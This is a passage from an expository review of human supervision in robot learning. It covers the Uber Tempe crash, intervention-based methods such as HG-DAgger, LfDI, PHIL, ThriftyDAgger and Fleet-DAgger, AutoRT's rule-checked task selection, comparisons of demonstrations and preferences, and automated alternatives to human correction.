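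Uber had also removed a safeguard against inattention. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave this task to the driver, who had to look away from the road to use a tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person might have seen the woman or discouraged the driver from watching television.

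Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

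### What late takeovers do to the training data

An inattentive supervisor also produces misleading data. The Tempe driver was looking down for almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving. An algorithm that learns from inaction, such as EIL, would have counted those minutes as approved driving.

Even attentive people need time to react. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second, and its supervisor takes over 0.7 seconds after it starts to go wrong. Seven bad actions then enter the data as approved, unless the algorithm marks the actions just before a takeover as suspect. If it marks a full second of actions, it also includes three that were fine.

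HG-DAgger, which copies only what the person does, avoids these false labels but still loses useful examples when the person intervenes late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that leaves its path and heads for a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the collision, the robot learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path.

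Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay alone by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, using a trained policy as the supervisor. With equal amounts of data, late takeovers lowered the average reward from 4,165 to 3,343, and about three times as many runs ended early.

Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks supervisors how late they were. It assumes that a supervisor takes over when the robot's errors over the last $w$ steps add up to more than the supervisor will tolerate:

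$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one action and $\alpha$ is the supervisor's tolerance, which is higher for a distracted supervisor than for an attentive one. After each takeover, the supervisor rates the delay from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed, or the takeover came too late to prevent the run from ending).

The algorithm uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. Suppose a supervisor with a tolerance of 3 took over during one stretch, and a supervisor with a tolerance of 1 left another alone. The first stretch must be worse, because its errors added up to more than 3, while the second's added up to no more than 1. If the tolerances were swapped, either stretch could be the worse one, so the algorithm would not use the pair.

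From these comparisons, LfDI learns the cost of each action with the same rule that Christiano and colleagues used for clips of robot behaviour. It also adds random noise to the person's actions and trains the cost function to give larger changes a higher cost. The policy then learns to copy the person where the person was in control, and to choose low-cost actions everywhere:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{all states}}\big[c(s,\pi(s))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human control}}\big[\lVert \pi(s)-a_h\rVert^2\big]$$

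(The full loss has a further term that keeps the network's weights small.)

People supervised a simulated car in three kinds of traffic. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Task | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Left turn at a junction | 45% | 44% | 40% |

On the motorway, LfDI also learned from additional driving without a supervisor. Without that data, its failure rate was 50%, a fairer comparison with HG-DAgger's 85%. The gain at the junction is small enough to be due to chance. A car that fails in a third of its runs is still far from safe, and all the tests were in simulation.

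The method depends on honest ratings. The researchers had told the supervisors roughly how attentive to be. Using that instruction as the label, instead of the supervisor's own rating, raised the motorway failure rate from 34% to 58%. But people may have reasons to hide a late reaction. The Tempe driver told investigators that they had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradicted this.

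### Showing what the robot is about to do

Giving the supervisor more warning can also reduce delay. Cai and colleagues' simulated cars displayed their predicted path on a screen. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL, a system that applies this idea to a real robot arm. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace. The path covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half-second. If it would lead to a mistake, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm with a hand controller.

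The policy continues to plan while the operator steers. PHIL pairs each rejected plan $A^-$ with the movements $A^+$ that the robot actually made from the same position. It treats the last plan shown before the operator lets go as accepted, so it does not use that one as a bad example. Training then favours the actual movements over the rejected plans:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)\big]\Big)$$

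Here $\ell$ measures how poorly the policy reproduces a sequence of movements, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference counts. A second loss makes the policy keep imitating its original demonstrations. PHIL does not need Cai and colleagues' assumption that a correction would still work a few steps later, because both sequences start from the same position.

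Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of policy on tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each policy learned from five attempts with corrections. A policy trained from scratch averaged a 70.3% success rate with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. A pretrained vision-language-action model averaged 76.9% with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger's operators had worked without the preview, so these differences combine the effects of the preview and the training method.

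A further test separated the two. Averaged over four tasks, with 25 trials per task, the success rates were:

| Training method | All corrections without preview | Three attempts without, two with | All corrections with preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 52% | 40% |
| Preferring corrections to rejected plans (PHIL) | 31% | 12% | 54% |

The preview helped PHIL considerably but did little for HG-DAgger when it was used for all the corrections. Copying a mixture of corrections made with and without the preview worked almost as well as the full PHIL method. The same mixture ruined PHIL's results, and the reason is unclear from the experiments. This could be a problem in practice, because even an operator with a preview will sometimes react late.

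The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Policies trained on corrections made without the preview often backed away and retried when nothing was wrong, apparently because so many of those corrections showed recoveries. Training on corrections made with the preview reduced this behavior about tenfold.

A preview gives the operator more time to react but does not stop them from looking at a phone. It also shows only the robot's own movement, so the operator still has to anticipate what other people will do.

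### Letting the robot ask for help: ThriftyDAgger

A person can do other work until the robot requests help, rather than watching it all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot request help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it predicts that it will fail.

Like HG-DAgger, the algorithm detects unfamiliar situations by measuring how much several policies disagree. Each policy is trained on a different random sample of the human data, and *novelty* is the average variance of the actions they propose.

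Familiar situations can also be difficult. A robot may have seen many examples of a ring approaching a peg and still jam the ring against the side. The algorithm therefore trains a value function $Q_{\text{goal}}$ that estimates the chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. The risk is

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_{\text{goal}}(s,a)$$

The robot asks for help if either the novelty or the risk exceeds its threshold. A user sets both thresholds by choosing a budget, such as 1% of time steps. The novelty threshold is then the value that only 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded, and the algorithm sets the risk threshold the same way. In one experiment with a 1% budget, novelty triggered a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

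The person hands back control when the robot's proposed action is close to the person's own and the risk is below its median. Because this limit is stricter than the one for requesting help, control does not keep switching between the person and the robot.

Hoque and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. They compared it with two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when it expects its action to differ from the person's:

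| Method | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers per successful training attempt | Human actions per successful training attempt | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | None | None | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | The robot | 3.9 | 20 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | The robot | 1.5 | 13 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | The person | 1.5 | 20 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | The robot | 0.9 | 44 | 73% |

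Removing either the novelty or the risk measure lowered ThriftyDAgger's success rate to 49%. The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the person then controls it. ThriftyDAgger's supervisor was interrupted less often than HG-DAgger's but performed more than twice as many actions per successful attempt. That extra data may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate. When a real surgical robot threaded a cable around pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human control and the difference in success was small. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10.

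The strongest evidence for letting robots call for help comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, participants played a card-matching game until a robot called for help. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots continuously to spot problems themselves. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and participants reported less frustration with ThriftyDAgger.

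The way robots call for help also matters. With SafeDAgger, the robots interrupted people 22 times on average, compared with eight for ThriftyDAgger, and completed only three tasks. Participants also found fewer matching cards because they kept having to leave the game.

ThriftyDAgger's "risk" covers task failures but not constraint violations, so a robot that reliably delivers a cup while knocking over a vase is rated low-risk. The thresholds are also relative, so they select roughly the most worrying 1% of situations whether 10% are dangerous or none are. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the intervention budget at night, when fewer operators are available, but the robot's surroundings may be just as dangerous then.

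### Ten people and a hundred robots: Fleet-DAgger

If several robots call at once, someone has to decide which gets help first. Suppose each robot needs a person 5% of the time, independently of the others. Ten robots would then take up half of one person's working time on average, but whenever one robot needs help, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. Robots in a fleet usually run the same policy, so an unfamiliar situation that affects all of them could produce many more calls at once.

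Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to allocate human help among robots. They noted that companies including Amazon, Waymo and Zoox already had people supervising robots remotely. Their method gives every robot a priority score and assigns free people to the robots with the highest scores. Each person stays with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

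The best of their scoring rules ranks the robots in this order:

1. Robots that have violated a constraint and need someone to reset them, such as a walking robot that has fallen over.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain about what to do.
3. Robots at risk of a violation, according to a risk critic like the one in Recovery RL.

Under the rule, fallen robots stay where they are early in training. They would soon fall again, so people can use their time better by teaching.

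To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues defined the *return on human effort*. For $M$ people and $N$ robots, it is

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1+\text{total time people spent helping}}\right]$$

In the experiments, the reward was 1 for each completed task, and one unit of human time was 100 steps. If ten people spend 200 units helping 100 robots complete 1,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 1,000/201, or about 0.50. If the robots complete the same number of tasks with half the help, the return is about 0.99.

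In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the return was up to 8.8 times as high as with the alternatives. This measure counts only lost work and time spent on resets, not the harm a violation does, so a broken vase and a fallen robot could count the same. On a task in which robot hands turned a cube, the rule that scored best on this measure led to more dropped cubes than some alternatives, because it kept getting the hands working again before they had learned not to drop the cube.

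Choosing robots at random sometimes taught the fleet nearly as much. The researchers tested the finished policies without further teaching, and the totals below are for 100 robots over 10,000 steps:

| Task | Successes after random help | Successes after prioritised help | Violations after random help | Violations after prioritised help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 746 | 771 | 340 | 289 |
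| Walking on four legs | 207 | 257 | 232 | 64 |
| Turning a cube in the hand | 7,360 | 6,033 | 2,954 | 2,344 |

Prioritising therefore reduced violations on all three tasks, but it did not always produce the most capable policy.

Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors for the 100 robots. On the two walking tasks, a single supervisor was constantly busy with resets because robots fell faster than one person could pick them up. More supervisors led to more successes, but 50 achieved hardly more than 25. Ten gave the best return on effort. This ratio of one supervisor to ten robots applies to simulated robots at a particular stage of learning, and anyone choosing a ratio for a fleet whose failures could injure someone would need to consider more than completed tasks.

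The supervisors in these simulations were trained policies with perfect awareness of every robot, and they could switch between robots instantly. The Tempe crash shows how unrealistic such attention can be. When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing cubes, the best rule outperformed the others by only a small margin, partly because people sometimes choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the robot uncertain in situations where it needs no help.

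### Supervising robots in real offices: AutoRT

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind used 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months. The robots made 77,000 attempts at tasks, with more than 20 working at once at peak times. Each person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

The system chose its own tasks. A vision-language model described what a robot could see, and a language model suggested things to do with the objects. The language model then checked its suggestions against written rules and decided whether a person, a scripted program or a learned policy should carry out each one. The rules prohibited tasks that needed two arms or involved people, animals, electrical equipment, or sharp, fragile or overly heavy objects. The developers added conventional physical safety controls because a language model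 may not follow its rules.

Ahn and colleagues checked 259 suggested tasks and found 31 unsafe or impossible. The language model had rejected 17 of them. The other 14 were all intended for a person steering the robot, who refused to do them. In a harder test, the researchers put the robot in front of people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules, only 18% of the suggested tasks were acceptable. Applying the rules when both suggesting and checking tasks raised the share to 83%, leaving 5 of 30 tasks unacceptable.

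Those 14 refusals show that a person can be a good safeguard, but the circumstances were favourable because the person had to carry out each task and so had to think about it first. Someone who only watches a robot begin a task has less reason to notice that the task is a bad idea.

AutoRT's supervisors also could not watch every robot all the time. While a person steered one robot, the other robots in the group got less attention. The researchers wanted as many human demonstrations as possible, even if people then helped the autonomous robots less often. People steered in only 4% of attempts and succeeded in 82% of those. The scripted program made about 95% of the attempts and succeeded in 21% of them. Most of the failures probably did little damage because the rules kept the robots away from fragile objects, but a fleet that handled hot drinks would need closer supervision.

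### Which dangers a robot can report

A robot can call for help only if it detects a problem. On the surgical robot, Recovery RL's risk critic failed to detect one before any of the remaining violations. In Tempe, the software placed the woman outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. It also kept changing its classification of her, which could have served as a warning if Uber's engineers had programmed the car to treat it as one.

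A robot's call for help must also come early enough. The Tempe alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for even an attentive person to prevent it. A robot arm above a table can usually stop and wait, as the robots did in ThriftyDAgger's card-game study, but a car at 44 mph or a humanoid on the stairs cannot pause until someone is free. The number of such machines per supervisor depends more on how long they can stay safe while waiting for help than on how often they call for it.

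Calls are therefore a good way to save supervisors' attention when robots are stuck and can wait, but a poor replacement for emergency braking, force limits and other protection that works without a person. Supervisors could also use some of the time saved to check robots that have not called. Fleet-DAgger's results with random help suggest that these checks can teach the robots a good deal, as well as reveal dangers the robots did not recognise.

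## What different kinds of human input contribute

A supervisor with an hour to spare could record demonstrations, make corrections, compare attempts or watch for dangers. Most experiments test only one of these, on different robots and tasks, so comparing their success rates does not reveal the best use of the hour. Fewer studies compare kinds of input directly. In 2026, several laboratories tested how much of the supervisor's work is unnecessary.

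### One formula for many kinds of input

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat nearly everything a person does to teach a robot as a choice. The person has a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ and picks one of them, $c^*$. Each option $c$ stands for some behaviour of the robot, $\psi(c)$, and the person is more likely to pick an option whose behaviour has a high reward $r$:

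$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

The number $\beta$ describes how reliable the person is. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, the person almost always picks the best option. Christiano and colleagues used this rule for comparisons, with two video clips as the options and $\beta = 1$.

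To apply the formula to other kinds of input, the robot's designers have to work out what else the person could have done:

| Input | The person's options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two attempts shown | The attempt itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm at that moment | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the corrected point |
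| Stop command | Pressing stop, or doing nothing | Standing still from then on, or the path the robot had planned |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any path that fits the words |

Suppose a robot is about to carry coffee over a laptop, and standing still has a reward of 0. If the planned path has a reward of −5, a person with $\beta = 1$ presses stop 99% of the time. If it has a reward of +1, the person presses stop 27% of the time. A press therefore multiplies the odds that the reward is −5 rather than +1 by 3.7. Not pressing is stronger evidence, and multiplies the odds that the reward is +1 rather than −5 by more than 100, but only if the person was watching, which the Tempe driver was not.

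The meaning of an instruction also depends on what else the person could have said. A robot can obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said "Stand still", so the instruction suggests that they want the robot to do something else.

### Why demonstrations tell more and are harder to give

Suppose a robot has to cross a room without knowing whether its owner wants it on or off the rug, near or far from the table, and fast or slow. The eight combinations of preferences are equally likely, each has one matching route, and a route's reward goes up by 1 for every preference it satisfies. A perfect demonstration reveals all three preferences, while a comparison between two routes that differ only in whether they cross the rug reveals only the preference about the rug.

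People are not perfect, so take $\beta = 2$. The owner then answers the rug comparison correctly 88% of the time. In a demonstration, the owner has to get three things right at once, and does so only 0.88³, or 68%, of the time. The demonstration still carries three times as much information, about 1.4 bits compared with 0.47. (One bit is a fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.)

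This assumes that the owner steers the robot as reliably as they judge comparisons. If awkward controls lower $\beta$ to 0.5 for demonstrations, a demonstration reflects each preference correctly only 62% of the time. The whole demonstration provides 0.13 bits of information, less than a third of what one comparison provides. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) similarly recommends comparisons because demonstrations are often difficult to give on a robot with many joints.

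Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. Their algorithm asked for whichever input would rule out more of the remaining reward functions. Demonstrations worked best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons later, for fine adjustments. Using both gave better results than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. The simulated teachers made no mistakes, which favours demonstrations.

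In another simulation, Jeon and colleagues taught a robot arm to balance moving efficiently against keeping its distance from a person and a table. They began with a hand-written reward that worked in two settings. Many other rewards fitted the same behaviour, and some took the arm too close to the person or the table in two new settings. One improved path and one comparison were enough to rule those rewards out.

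### Errors that more input does not fix

The formula assumes that human errors are random and so average out over enough choices. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that such models are too simple, and that researchers need more realistic ones to design and test their algorithms.

For example, *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) cites evidence that people want autonomous cars to take fewer risks than they take themselves when driving. A car that applies the formula to its owner's late braking will infer that the owner likes late braking, and each further demonstration will strengthen that inference. Asking the owner to compare two recorded drives could correct it.

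The robot can also be wrong about what the person's choices refer to. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a test with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparison questions. One algorithm accounted for only two features of the task, while the answers concerned a third. It got worse with more answers because it interpreted every one as being about those two features. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than an engineer would have written by hand.

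### Demonstrations first

Waytowich and colleagues proposed an order for the different roles. In their Cycle-of-Learning, a person demonstrates the task, then intervenes while the robot tries it, then only evaluates, and finally leaves the robot to practise with the reward it has learned. They suggest moving to the next stage when, for example, the robot reaches a set level of performance or its actions have a higher estimated advantage than the person's.

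Goecks, Gremillion and Lawhern (2018) tested the first two stages in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*. A simulated quadrotor had to land on a perch using images from a downward-facing camera. People first demonstrated the landing, and the drone learned to copy them. They then took over whenever it misbehaved, and it learned from those corrections too. For the same amount of human interaction, it completed the task more often than a drone trained on demonstrations alone, and it needed 32% less data on average to reach that performance. This result agrees with those from real delivery robots and assembly arms, but it provides little evidence about safety because a simulated crash damages nothing.

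*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) presents DemPref, a method that learns a reward first from demonstrations and then from people's answers to comparison questions that the robot chooses. The method includes a rule for when the robot should stop asking.

### A robot that chooses what kind of question to ask

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) let the robot decide the order for itself. Their algorithm, *INQUIRE*, can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two attempts, or a verdict of good or bad on one attempt. It keeps many guesses about the reward and looks for a question to which different guesses predict different answers. The expected gain from a question is proportional to

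$$G = \sum_{c}\sum_{\omega} P(c\mid\omega)\,\log\frac{P(c\mid\omega)}{\bar{P}(c)}$$

where $P(c\mid\omega)$ is the probability of answer $c$ if guess $\omega$ is right, and $\bar{P}(c)$ is the average of that probability over all the guesses. If every guess predicts the same answers, each fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the question is worthless.

Fitzgerald and colleagues ran INQUIRE on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. In the three where the robot could ask for demonstrations, it asked for one and then switched to comparisons, though it occasionally asked for another demonstration in the landing task. In the fourth, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. Averaged over the problems, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than both learners restricted to one kind of question and DemPref, which always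 began with three demonstrations.

Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position. Demonstrations from the same position are nearly identical, so two of DemPref's three added little information.

The robot can also take the person's effort into account. The researchers set the effort at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict, and divided each question's information gain by the logarithm of its effort. INQUIRE then asked for more verdicts. The logarithm keeps the penalty mild. Although a demonstration is assigned four times the effort of a verdict, INQUIRE chooses it once it is expected to yield 1.9 times as much information.

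The costs were invented, and the teacher was a program that gave ideal answers. INQUIRE also used the same $\beta$ for every kind of question, which leaves out the difference between steering and judging in the rug example. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ separately for each kind, which would require measuring how well real people answer.

### What people find difficult

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) supplied some of the missing measurements in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. They recruited people online, and 144 completed the study, half of them on a spacecraft-landing game and half on captions for pictures. Everybody tried four kinds of input and answered five questions of each kind:

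| Kind of input | Landing game | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Land the craft using four keys | Type a caption |
| Categorising | Give a recorded landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Do the same for a caption |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two landings | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a landing with a slider | Mark the parts of the picture that justify a caption |

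While they worked, participants had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. Slow reactions suggest the main task is taking up a lot of attention. The researchers recorded how long each answer took, and participants rated their mental effort, frustration and confidence.

In both tasks, participants took longest over evaluating, found it the most frustrating and rated it the hardest. In the landing game, sorting took longer than either showing or categorising, and participants were less confident in their answers. They ranked showing as their favourite in that game, but in the picture task they ranked it third and categorising first.

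The reaction times did not match the ratings. In the picture task, people noticed the pink circle fastest while evaluating, although they rated evaluating the most demanding. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the longer answers gave people more opportunities to look at the circle.

Koppol and colleagues' results contradict the common assumption that choosing between two attempts is easier than giving a demonstration. But landing a craft with four keys is far easier than steering two arms with 14 motor commands, so the result may not hold for harder demonstrations. The researchers classify takeovers as "evaluating", but their study didn't include any, so the poor ratings for marking the best part of a video may not apply to a safety driver. They also did not measure how accurate people's answers were or train a robot on them. People can be confident and wrong, like those who were fooled by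 the simulated gripper that only seemed to hold its object.

According to *Here's What I've Learned*, questions that a robot chooses only to learn as much as possible often confuse the people answering them.

### Scripted corrections from one demonstration: AutoSERL

The operator of HIL-SERL records demonstrations and then has to stay with the robot to correct it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked at when those operators step in and replaced them with rules. Their system, AutoSERL, appears in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Operators mostly intervened when the arm hovered around one spot, when a mistaken critic drove it away from the target, or when it was about to hit something. AutoSERL handles these cases as follows:

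1. A person records one demonstration, keeping clear of obstacles, and marks two recovery points on it. One is a safe position, and at the other the object in the gripper is in firm contact with its target.
2. While the robot practises, a window slides along the recorded path. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, the system moves the gripper to within 5 mm of it.
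3. If the robot makes almost no progress between the two recovery points for 20 steps, the system treats it as stuck. It moves the arm back to the safe point and replays that part of the demonstration.
4. Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten of these interventions, the system switches them off for good.

AutoSERL uses SERL's learning algorithm and adds the scripted movements to its data in the same way as an operator's corrections. The table shows the training time each method needed to succeed in 50 out of 50 test attempts, and how SERL performed after the same training time as AutoSERL. SERL and HIL-SERL each started with 20 demonstrations.

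| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL's success in AutoSERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min | 40% |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0% |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0% |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 12% |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0% |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0% |

These results suggest that on such tasks, the robot needs something to bring it back to useful positions, and it matters little whether that is a person. The robot also improved on what it was shown, learning to insert the plug in 54 steps from a clumsy demonstration that took 99.

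However, the conditions suited a script because the robot started each attempt from the same position in all six tasks, so one recorded path always led to the goal. In another test, Liu and colleagues varied the starting position of the power plug by up to 3 cm. AutoSERL still did better than SERL, but they did not run HIL-SERL for comparison. They expect AutoSERL to struggle when a task can go wrong in many ways, because a single path contains too little information about how to recover.

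Poorly designed guidance can also worsen a robot's performance. Without the recovery rule, the robot did worse than with SERL, apparently because the sliding window led it into positions where it got stuck. When the researchers left the interventions on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined.

With AutoSERL, people still recorded the demonstration, chose the recovery points and labelled each attempt a success or failure. Its rules depend only on where the gripper is relative to the recorded path, so they would not stop the arm if someone reached into the workspace.

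### Predicted corrections from videos of people

*Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), which is meant to let a robot work out its own corrections when it has no recorded path to return to. The researchers used videos of people to train one model that predicts the result of an action and another that estimates progress towards the goal. They then adapted both to the robot using its own successes and failures. Starting from a failed state, DGAC proposes many actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the one with the highest estimated progress. The chosen action becomes a training example for the policy.

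Across seven real tasks on a mobile robot and a fixed arm, average success rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention. Chen and colleagues also started from a pretrained vision-language-action model that succeeded 62.7% of the time after fine-tuning. DGAC raised that to 88.0%, and RECAP to 68.0%.

The researchers ran RECAP without its human corrections, so the comparison does not show that predicted corrections are better than a person's. It does suggest that RECAP improves a robot slowly without human corrections, since its tags add no new actions. DGAC does add new actions, but only for failures the robot can still recover from, which excludes a plate that is already broken.

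People contribute at an earlier stage here. They performed the tasks in the videos, and the robot's starting policy learned from human examples. A person, or a program that a person has checked, must also separate the successful attempts from the failed ones.

### Practising only the weak steps: PARTS

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, reduced the need for corrections by choosing more carefully what the robot practises. If a task has several steps and the robot completes step $i$ with probability $p_i$, it completes the whole task with a probability of roughly

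$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N$$

A robot that completes each of four steps 98% of the time and a fifth step 50% of the time finishes 46% of its attempts. Raising the fifth step to 95% would raise the overall success rate to 88%, while perfecting the other four would raise it only to 50%.

The PARTS system leaves a pretrained model unchanged and trains a small extra policy for each weak step. The extra policy adjusts the model's movements within fixed limits and earns a reward when that step succeeds, even if the task fails later.

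A person picks out the weak steps and writes a "contract" for each. In LEGO sorting, for example, the contract for grasping lets the extra policy change only how far the gripper opens. A grasp succeeds if the brick rises at least 5 cm and stays in the gripper for a second. Coding agents (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) turn the contract into programs that switch the extra policy on, check for success and set up the next attempt. People review the programs' decisions, and the agents then revise the code.

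When one robot arm had to unplug a cable connector and insert it into another router, 29 minutes of practice raised success from 10 to 19 out of 20 attempts. On two tasks with a two-armed robot, Su and colleagues report a rise from 32% to 61%. These figures appear to be averages of two different measures: the share of LEGO bricks sorted, which rose from 54% to 82%, and the rate of complete success at putting earbuds in their case, which rose from 10% to 40%.

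With the same amount of robot practice on the cable task, RL Token succeeded 14 times out of 20, DSRL 13 times, and EXPO-FT, a method that also retrains the large model, four times. None of them received human corrections, which EXPO-FT normally uses and RL Token allows, so the test compares how well the methods do without a person's help and doesn't measure how much corrections would help.

People still did much of the work. The starting models for the two-armed tasks learned from 10.7 hours of demonstrations for the bricks and 8.5 hours for the earbuds, mostly from a public collection. Labels and resets were automatic for the bricks and the cable. For the earbuds, a person checked the labels, because an earbud resting on the case looks much like one properly seated. The person also pulled seated earbuds out and picked up any that fell on the floor.

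Restarting each earbud attempt from nearly the same position was convenient, but it made the practice too uniform, and the extra policies then did worse in the full task. Su and colleagues dealt with this by periodically retraining on all the successes and a sample of the failures.

### Fleets and simulations built by coding agents

More robots can collect more experience without anyone correcting them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply what they call Collective Experience Learning to 96 robots. Any manual work that each attempt requires also grows with the fleet. If each robot makes one attempt a minute and a person takes ten seconds to reset each scene, 96 robots need 16 people just for resets.

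Simulated robots need no resets. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) describes work by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and collaborators in which coding agents build the simulation and write the reward, without any demonstrations. If a simulated arm fails to drop a syringe into a disposal box, the agent can change the shape of the box or rewrite the reward and try again. O'Shei objects that the robot then adapts to the simulator's assumptions rather than to the friction, loose gears and sensor noise of a real arm. People still have to test the policy on hardware and notice when an agent's reward favours the wrong behaviour.

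### Will people stay in the training loop?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder (2026) expects simulation to win, based on the history of language models. These models first learned by imitating web text, then carefully chosen examples, many of which companies paid people to write. They remained confidently wrong about many things until developers added reinforcement learning, which scored whether their answers were right. Most of the computing for training language models now goes into that stage.

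Vedder describes robots as still at the imitation stage, where laboratories train large models on demonstrations and then improve them with DAgger-style corrections. Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable, and concludes that reinforcement learning has to take over. Vedder is highly confident that this reinforcement learning will happen in conventional physics simulators that reproduce real scenes, and that the trained policy will then transfer back to the real robot.

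Correction takes a lot of operator time, and how serious a problem this is depends on the number of tasks. HIL-SERL needed about two hours of training per task. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take one operator 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, which a large company could easily afford. The total becomes unmanageable if every new kitchen or connector counts as a new task, as it may for small policies that learn only one thing. A large general model could need less correction per task, because corrections on one task may help with others.

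The comparison with language models is also weak because robot simulators only approximate the real world. A language model learning to program can run its programs on a real computer, so there is no gap between training and use, but a robot trained in simulation practises on a cable that behaves only roughly like a real one. Vedder's approach therefore depends on software that can simulate contact accurately, and contact is where assembly robots most often fail.

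The experiments without live corrections support part of Vedder's case by showing that a script or a predictive model can replace the operator on some tasks. But all three systems practised on real robots, so the results are not evidence for simulation. The systems worked best where the goal was easy to check and a failed attempt did little damage.

People are harder to replace when they know something missing from the reward, as the operators in the bell-pressing task did. A simulator would also have rewarded the sideways swipe they stopped, unless someone had thought to forbid it. An engineer can add such a rule once somebody has noticed the problem, which at present usually requires a person to watch a real robot.

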